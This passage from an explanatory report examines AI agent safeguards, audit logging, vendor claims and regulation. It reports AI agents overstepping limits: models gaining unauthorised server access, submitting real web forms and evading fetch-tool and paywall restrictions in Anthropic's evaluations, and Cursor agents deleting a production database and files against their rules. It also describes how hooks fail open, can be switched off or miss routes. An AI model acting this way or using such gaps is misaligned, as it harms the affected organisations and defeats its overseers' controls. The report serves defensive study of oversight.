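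Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the unintended actions into four kinds. Models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic rates the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. Outsiders will find that rating hard to check because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and some of the details, partly at the organisations' request.

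After its records had proved too slow, Anthropic went beyond better logging. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as Bot Mutiny quotes the report. It also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

An earlier investigation shows how hard it is to search records on this scale. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. The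 scan missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring about the worst cases but leaves out milder ones, and Anthropic considers the actions in its October report, including the police tip, significantly less severe than the four incidents. No company can have people read 481 million transcripts, so the detective control here relied on a model's judgement, which is prone to the same kinds of error as a classifier that approves actions.

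### The missing Copilot entries

Anthropic had the relevant records but took months to find them. In 2025, customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents, were missing some of the records they relied on.

When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the customer's audit log normally shows that Copilot opened the file for that employee. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, noticed that this didn't always happen, as Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes. If the user asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer, Copilot still summarised the file but the log didn't record the access. Korman found the flaw by accident, because Pistachio was developing a feature that depended on the log and the entries turned out to be unreliable. This suggests that ordinary users had caused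 gaps without meaning to. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the problem a year earlier.

Accounts differ on what was missing. Korman describes an empty log. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says Microsoft recorded events for these interactions, but with a gap in their contents. If an event was recorded without the file's name, the log would pass Nian and colleagues' first measure, whether the action appears at all, but fail the second. Either way, a company could not tell from the log who had read a confidential file.

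Hash chains and signatures wouldn't have exposed the gap, since nobody had altered anything. A second record, such as one kept by the file storage, might have exposed it if Copilot's reads were logged there separately.

Microsoft told Korman that the full fix would arrive on 17 August 2025. It rated the flaw "important" but issued no public vulnerability number because customers didn't need to install anything. On 14 August, it told Korman that it had no plans to inform them. But the fix applied to new entries, so a customer investigating a leak from that June would still be relying on an incomplete log, perhaps without knowing it. As an example, Korman said that companies covered by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, may depend on these logs to meet their legal duties.

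Some audit logs omit fields by design. Microsoft's main audit log records only metadata about Copilot use, not the text of the prompts, as Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains, and investigators have to get the prompts from a separate Microsoft tool. This gives employees some privacy, but it also means the audit log alone can't show whether they followed a rule about what they may ask.

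The case shows why companies need logs even where a log can't undo the harm. An employee who plans to join a competitor may be fully entitled to open the files, so file permissions won't stop them. The pattern of access may be the only sign that something is wrong. The company can use it to block the next download or to support a claim in court, even if the competitor has already read some of the files.

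### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires both records and the means to intervene, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to disregard or override its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Approval gates are one way to provide this oversight, but Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems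 to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, suspend its use if they find a serious risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

A company could therefore meet Article 12, but not Article 14, with a record-only control. It would also have to test the stop button, because in several of the frameworks Khan examined, an action could still take effect after the operator had cancelled the run.

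These articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed amendments that move the date to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the most detailed requirements come from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must choose controls from it, and many companies use it voluntarily. It groups enforcement and record-keeping controls into separate families. In the access-control family, AC-3 requires a system to enforce the permissions the organisation has approved, and AC-6 requires least privilege. AC-25 describes a reference monitor in nearly the same terms as Anderson's 1972 report, but it is not in any of NIST's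 three standard baselines, so adopting it is optional.

The audit family sets out which events to record, what each entry must contain, and how to protect the log from tampering. An organisation can't satisfy AC-3 with a log. One audit control, AU-5, comes close to a gate. It requires a response when logging fails, and an optional enhancement has the system shut down or reduce its functions unless it has another way to keep records. With that enhancement, the shop's agent would have to stop issuing refunds whenever its log broke. The enhancement would have helped Copilot's customers only if the software had detected that entries were missing.

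Newer American rules are still unwritten. Six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It is not yet known whether those standards will require controls that can stop an action, or only records for the auditors to read.

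## Where do vendors' claims exceed what their controls enforce?

Until such standards exist, buyers depend mainly on what vendors write about their own products. Sales pages and launch posts describe what a product achieves, while manuals describe how it works and what its limits are. These accounts often differ, though not always because the vendor has said something false.

Suppose a supplier offers the shop a ready-made refund agent. If the supplier writes that the agent cannot refund more than $100, but the only limit is a line in the prompt, the claim is false. If the supplier writes that the agent supports refund limits but doesn't mention that customers have to switch them on, the claim is true but leaves out something the owner needs to know. If the supplier writes only "refund guardrails" and the owner takes this to mean a cap, the owner has assumed something the supplier didn't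 claim.

### Cursor's destructive guardrails

After a Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's live database, Crane complained that the agent had broken its rules despite the protection Cursor advertised. Crane quoted Cursor's documentation as saying that its "Destructive Guardrails" "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might damage production systems.

The quoted sentence resembles Cursor's descriptions of its hooks, which work much like Claude Code's. Hooks block nothing until someone installs them, and Crane doesn't mention any at PocketOS. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected," but the two safeguards that Crane says failed were both instructions: Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules. If Cursor's sentence was about hooks, it accurately described what a customer could set up, but the quoted part leaves out that the customer has to do it.

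Even a customer with a hook might have lost the data. Cursor suggests using hooks to block database DROP statements, for example, but this agent deleted the volume with a web request to Railway that contained no DROP statement.

Crane also cited Cursor's advice that a person should approve privileged operations. An older version of Cursor's *Agent Security* said the company's primary protection was guardrails on the agent, "including requiring manual approval for sensitive actions by default". The agent sent its request to Railway from the command line, so an approval prompt could have stopped it. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had turned these prompts off, whether somebody approved the command, or whether Cursor failed to show a prompt. Cursor's statement about its default would be false only in the last case.

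The ABC News story of 30 April, Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, contains no reply from Cursor. Crane reports that Cursor did respond to an incident in December 2025, when an agent in Plan Mode deleted files after the user had told it to run nothing. Cursor had marketed Plan Mode as read-only until the user approves. A Cursor employee acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement", accepting that the mode was supposed to block such actions. Neither Crane nor ABC reports a similar statement from Cursor about the destructive guardrails, so a customer can't tell from their accounts whether the database deletion showed a fault in the product or a limit of its design.

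### One route described as all of them

*Hooks for security and platform teams*, an undated post on Cursor's blog by Feldstein, Scherr and McPeak, says that Runlayer uses Cursor's hooks to wrap the tools an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol. The post says this gives organisations control and visibility "over all agent-to-tool interactions". But Cursor's agent also has built-in tools for running commands and editing files, which don't go through that protocol, so "all" is an overstatement unless Runlayer also uses other hooks. Cursor's technical manual, *Hooks*, describes the same integration without the word "all".

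Another partner, MintMCP, uses the hooks that run before and after a protocol call to build what the post calls a "complete inventory" of tool servers. According to the manual, those hooks don't run in Cursor's cloud agents. The inventory would miss any server that only a cloud agent uses, unless MintMCP has another way to detect it.

*Guardrails for Cursor*, from the gateway vendor hoop.dev, says that a gateway between Cursor and a database can block destructive commands "because hoop.dev is the only place the traffic passes". That is true only if the customer has closed every other connection to the database.

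hoop.dev's sales page *Dangerous Action Prevention Enterprise License* offers rules that "stop destructive commands before they fire". This claim holds only for commands that reach the rules. hoop.dev distinguishes instructions from gates in *Putting access controls around Cursor*, which describes a hypothetical auditor asking how a company stops its agent from damaging production data. The company fails the audit if it points to a line in a prompt, and hoop.dev says real guardrails belong where the agent can't edit them.

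### A classifier among the hard boundaries

Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls*, a guide for corporate customers, divides safety measures into security controls and steering. Cursor calls the security controls deterministic and says they enforce "hard boundaries" whatever the model suggests. It counts Auto-review as a security control, although Auto-review leaves some decisions to a language model. Cursor warns at the top of the guide that language models can give different outputs for the same input and cannot be relied on to always make safe decisions.

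Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* describes Auto-review more accurately, as a "best-effort" guardrail that customers should pair with deterministic ones. A security team that read only the first guide would rely too heavily on the classifier.

Cursor's hooks have the same ambiguity. The hardening guide lists hooks as deterministic, which is usually true of hooks that run an ordinary script. But a customer can also write a hook as a plain-English question for a fast model to answer, such as whether a command looks safe. Cursor recommends these prompt hooks for "policy enforcement without writing custom scripts". Cursor can enforce a "no" by blocking the command, but "enforcement" is too strong a word for the model's decision, which isn't deterministic.

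### Defaults that changed or that fail open

Cursor's guide for corporate customers says that, by default, Cursor asks for approval before running any terminal command. A few paragraphs later, it says that the default in version 3.6 and above is Auto-review, which runs many commands without asking. Cursor probably wrote the first statement for an older version and never updated it, but a buyer who relies on it is still misinformed.

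The guide also presents "enforcement hooks" as hard boundaries, but Cursor provides only the mechanism for running hooks that the customer has to supply. If a hook crashes, times out or returns something Cursor can't read, the action goes ahead unless the customer has set that hook to fail closed. The hooks manual documents all of this, but the guide's summary of hard boundaries leaves it out.

Two of the guide's sample scripts appear to have this problem. One checks a file for GitHub keys before the agent reads it, and the other checks a prompt for keys before Cursor sends it to the model. When either script finds a key, it prints a refusal and exits with code 3 or code 1. According to the hooks manual, Cursor blocks an action on code 2 and reads the script's printed answer on code 0. It treats any other code as a hook failure and lets the action proceed. If Cursor applies that rule here,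 both scripts detect keys but fail to block them. Customers who have copied the scripts should test them with a fake key.

In Cursor, a hook that runs before every kind of tool can return "allow", "deny" or "ask", but according to the manual, Cursor accepts "ask" without enforcing it. A developer who didn't read that note might think the hook was sending risky actions to a person for approval.

In *Company wide*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, Aidan_Do1 asked for a company-wide policy that always required explicit approval for certain commands. A reply recommended enforcement hooks. Another user objected that hooks are "not enforcing in nature" if they sit on the developer's machine, where the developer can comment them out for a session. The answer was to distribute them through device-management software or team settings. That is a good answer, but it means that whether the hooks enforce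 the policy, as their name implies, depends on how the company installs them.

### Rules that "enforce" and checks that come too late

In the same guide, Cursor tells customers to use rules, its form of written instruction, to "enforce architectural patterns" and set security requirements. Further down, it says rules are "suggestions, not guarantees" and tells customers to add hooks for anything the agent must obey. This is a mild case of presenting an instruction as a safeguard, because the correction is in the same section.

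Cursor's guide also doesn't clearly distinguish blocking from recording. It says that a hook running "after code generation" can scan the code before it reaches the disk, but it doesn't specify which hook. Cursor's file-edit hook runs after the edit, so it can report a password in the new code but can't keep it out of the file. A customer could scan the code in time with the general hook that runs before any tool.

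Enkrypt AI, which sells checks for Cursor, is clearer about this. The README for its hooks lists when each one runs and whether it can block. Hooks that run before a prompt or a tool call can block, while Enkrypt AI marks those that run after a tool call or a response as "audit only".

### "Cannot be bypassed"

*Hooks as Guardrails*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code from Claude CLI Mastery, calls hooks the only safety layer that "cannot be bypassed", even when the user has told Claude Code to skip permission checks. That may be true of that option, but it is wrong as a general claim, because a developer can switch off most hooks, and when a hook fails, the action goes ahead by default.

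Anthropic's own manual is more cautious than this guide, which Anthropic didn't write. But a developer searching for help may well find the guide first, and the manual's caution is then of little use.

Readers can also misunderstand an accurate claim. On 5 August 2026, Anthropic launched a feature that sends text to a company's own data-protection server and blocks whatever the server rejects. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) says the feature enforces policy on "every prompt and tool call response" before it reaches the model. This covers what the model receives, but a busy reader might think it covers everything an agent does. If the shop's agent requests a $400 refund, the response to that tool call arrives after the processor has paid, so blocking the response doesn't recover the money.

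### What vendors can say in their defence

Cursor's guide has some of the plainest warnings in the industry. It says that the list of approved commands is "best-effort, not a security boundary", and that the file for hiding documents from the agent isn't a security boundary either. It also says that no security boundary separates an agent from the user's account, so an agent can delete whatever the user can. Anyone who reads the whole guide learns most of the limits described here, but not the contradictions.

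Anthropic's manuals also describe the limits of its controls. *Hooks as approval gates* shows how to require a change ticket before an agent deploys software, then lists three limits of its example. One is that the script recognises the production server by a label, and whoever adds a server chooses its label. Anthropic therefore advises having the production server check the ticket too, which puts the deciding check in the system of record.

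Vendors also argue that customers share the responsibility. Cursor's hardening guide says that Cursor secures the platform and the customer configures the agent's controls. This division is practical in one respect, because Cursor can't know which of a customer's databases matter. But according to the same guide, most of the settings that enforce anything are available only to Enterprise customers. A small company like PocketOS may therefore be responsible for controlling the agent without having access to those settings, although it can still limit what its tokens can access and use the operating system's file permissions.

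The last argument is that no single layer has to catch every bad action. If one check misses a tenth of bad actions and a second, unrelated check also misses a tenth, together they miss only a hundredth. But the checks have to fail for different reasons. A permission rule and a hook that both read only the text of a command will miss the same scripts.

Vendors should still describe partial controls accurately, so that customers can see what else they need. Cursor's guide warns that agents have the user's full powers, but soon afterwards concludes that built-in approvals and hooks "provide sufficient control" for most enterprises. It gives no evidence for that conclusion.

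### What the law says about deceptive claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer who is acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. A false claim of "all" could therefore be deceptive, and so could failing to mention a default setting. A warning in the manual helps the vendor only if a reasonable customer would have seen it before relying on the sales page.

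In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. The commission alleged that they had deceived customers about "Active Listening", a marketing service they sold as AI-powered. The case concerned whether the service did what its sellers claimed, and did not involve controls on agents.

In an earlier case, the FTC imposed an order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, objecting to penalising a developer because other people might misuse a general tool. The commission withdrew the order after Ferguson became chair, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion article of 2 October 2026. The Rytr case was about what a product could be used for, so the withdrawal doesn't protect a vendor that misdescribes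 its own safeguards.

The FTC is now investigating agent controls more directly. Zweifel-Keegan reports that its inquiry covers OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reportedly looks at agents' safety controls and at incidents of agents acting outside their sandboxes. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the demands cover security incidents, safeguarding practices and marketing materials. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

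Investigators could compare the companies' marketing with their internal practice, as a careful buyer would, but with far better evidence. A demand for documents isn't an accusation, though, and as of mid-October the FTC had announced no finding against either company.

States can also challenge safety claims under consumer-protection laws. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that it had misled users about how safe its chatbot was. The suit concerns conversations, not agents' actions.

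A company that deploys an agent can't count on passing the blame to its vendor. Ferguson rejects the idea that an agent's independence shields the company behind it, and has said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task and which limits were in force. This is one commentator's prediction, not a rule, but if it is right, the shop would have to show that its $100 limit was active on the day of the refund and couldn't rely on the supplier's brochure.

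### Saying in advance what counts as a flaw

Lawsuits come after the loss, but a vendor can make its claims easier to check beforehand by stating which of its controls it will repair if somebody gets past them. Microsoft has done this for Windows since September 2018. Under its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, last revised in May 2026, Microsoft intends to issue a fix or guidance for a reported flaw if it defeats the purpose of a security boundary or a security feature and is severe enough.

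Microsoft's criteria list ten boundaries, including one between different users' data and one between virtual machines. Nothing else counts as a boundary unless Microsoft names it. A separate list covers defence-in-depth features, which help but have limits by design, and Microsoft doesn't promise to fix bypasses of them.

Features with similar purposes can fall on opposite sides of this division. Windows Defender Application Control and AppLocker both stop unauthorised programs from running, but Microsoft intends to repair flaws only in the first. A customer would have trouble telling the two apart by their stated goals alone. User Account Control, the familiar approval prompt that appears before a program changes the whole system, is also on the defence-in-depth list, which means Microsoft treats it as useful but not as a boundary.

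Agent vendors could publish the same kind of list as Microsoft, and their manuals already provide part of it in phrases such as "not a security boundary". With a full list, customers would know before an incident like the Plan Mode bug whether the vendor would treat it as a defect. However, Microsoft decides which list each feature goes on and reserves the right to make exceptions. A list also shows only that the vendor has accepted responsibility for a boundary, not that the boundary works.

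Independent tests can supply some of that evidence. A vendor could run Toyoda and colleagues' 15 scripted actions against each release and publish which ones its product checked. Within minutes, the results would expose a false claim that the product checks "all" actions, though they would measure only coverage.

### Proving that a check ran

The shop's owner can't inspect an agent that a supplier runs on its own servers, so the supplier might claim to use a well-known guardrail but skip it to save money. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), from Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, proposes a way to detect this without making the supplier reveal its prompts.

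The method relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer that can produce a signed statement about the program running inside it. It works in four steps:

1. The supplier loads an open-source program containing the guardrail and its settings. The environment computes a hash of the program, m.
2. The supplier loads its private agent, which can act only through that program.
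3. For each request x and response r, the program computes d = Hash(x, r). The environment signs a statement containing m and d.
4. The customer computes both hashes independently and compares them, then checks the signature against the cloud provider's published key.

If the supplier changes a line of the guardrail, m no longer matches, and if it edits the response afterwards, d no longer matches. Jin and colleagues simulated both kinds of tampering and also altered the signed statement. The checks caught all 210 attempts.

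If the shop's supplier put the $100 limit into such a program, the owner could confirm both the limit and the code, because the hash covers the settings too.

With the protection, guardrails and responses took 25% to 38% longer, and the signed statement added about a tenth of a second. The cloud computer cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as a basic one that could run the same agent, because the whole program has to fit in protected memory.

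A valid proof doesn't show that the guardrail judged correctly. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest supplier can also study the open-source guardrail and design an agent that fools it. If the program has a flaw that lets the agent run its own commands inside the protected area, the agent may avoid the guardrail altogether despite the valid proof.

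The customer also has to trust the cloud provider and any outside services that the program calls. In the experiment, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the proof covered only the code that called it, and the customer had to trust the service. Each proof applies to one response, so it can't rule out a second, unguarded copy of the agent with the same payment key. Only a limit at the payment processor would cover that copy. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

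### What a disclosure card could contain

Most buyers won't verify hashes, but they could read a short, standard description of each control. Enkrypt AI's list of which hooks can block is a simple example. A fuller description would answer the five questions from the first section and state the default. The one below describes a Cursor hook that runs before shell commands, using answers from Cursor's manual.

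| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is it on by default? | No; somebody has to install a hook |
| Where does the decision happen? | In a script that Cursor starts, or in a language model if the customer writes a prompt hook |
| Which routes does it cover? | Shell commands that the agent runs through Cursor, except in the early read-only turns of some cloud sessions |
| Who can switch it off? | Whoever can edit the hook's file, or the team's dashboard for hooks managed there |
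| What happens when it fails? | The command runs, unless the customer has set the hook to fail closed |
| Does it act before the effect? | Yes |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), compiled by outside researchers, documents 30 widely used agents under six headings, including autonomy and control, evaluation, and safety, and looks for trends in how open their developers are. Buyers can use it to compare what developers disclose about whole products. Choosing a control requires more detail, because two hooks in the same product can belong to different classes.
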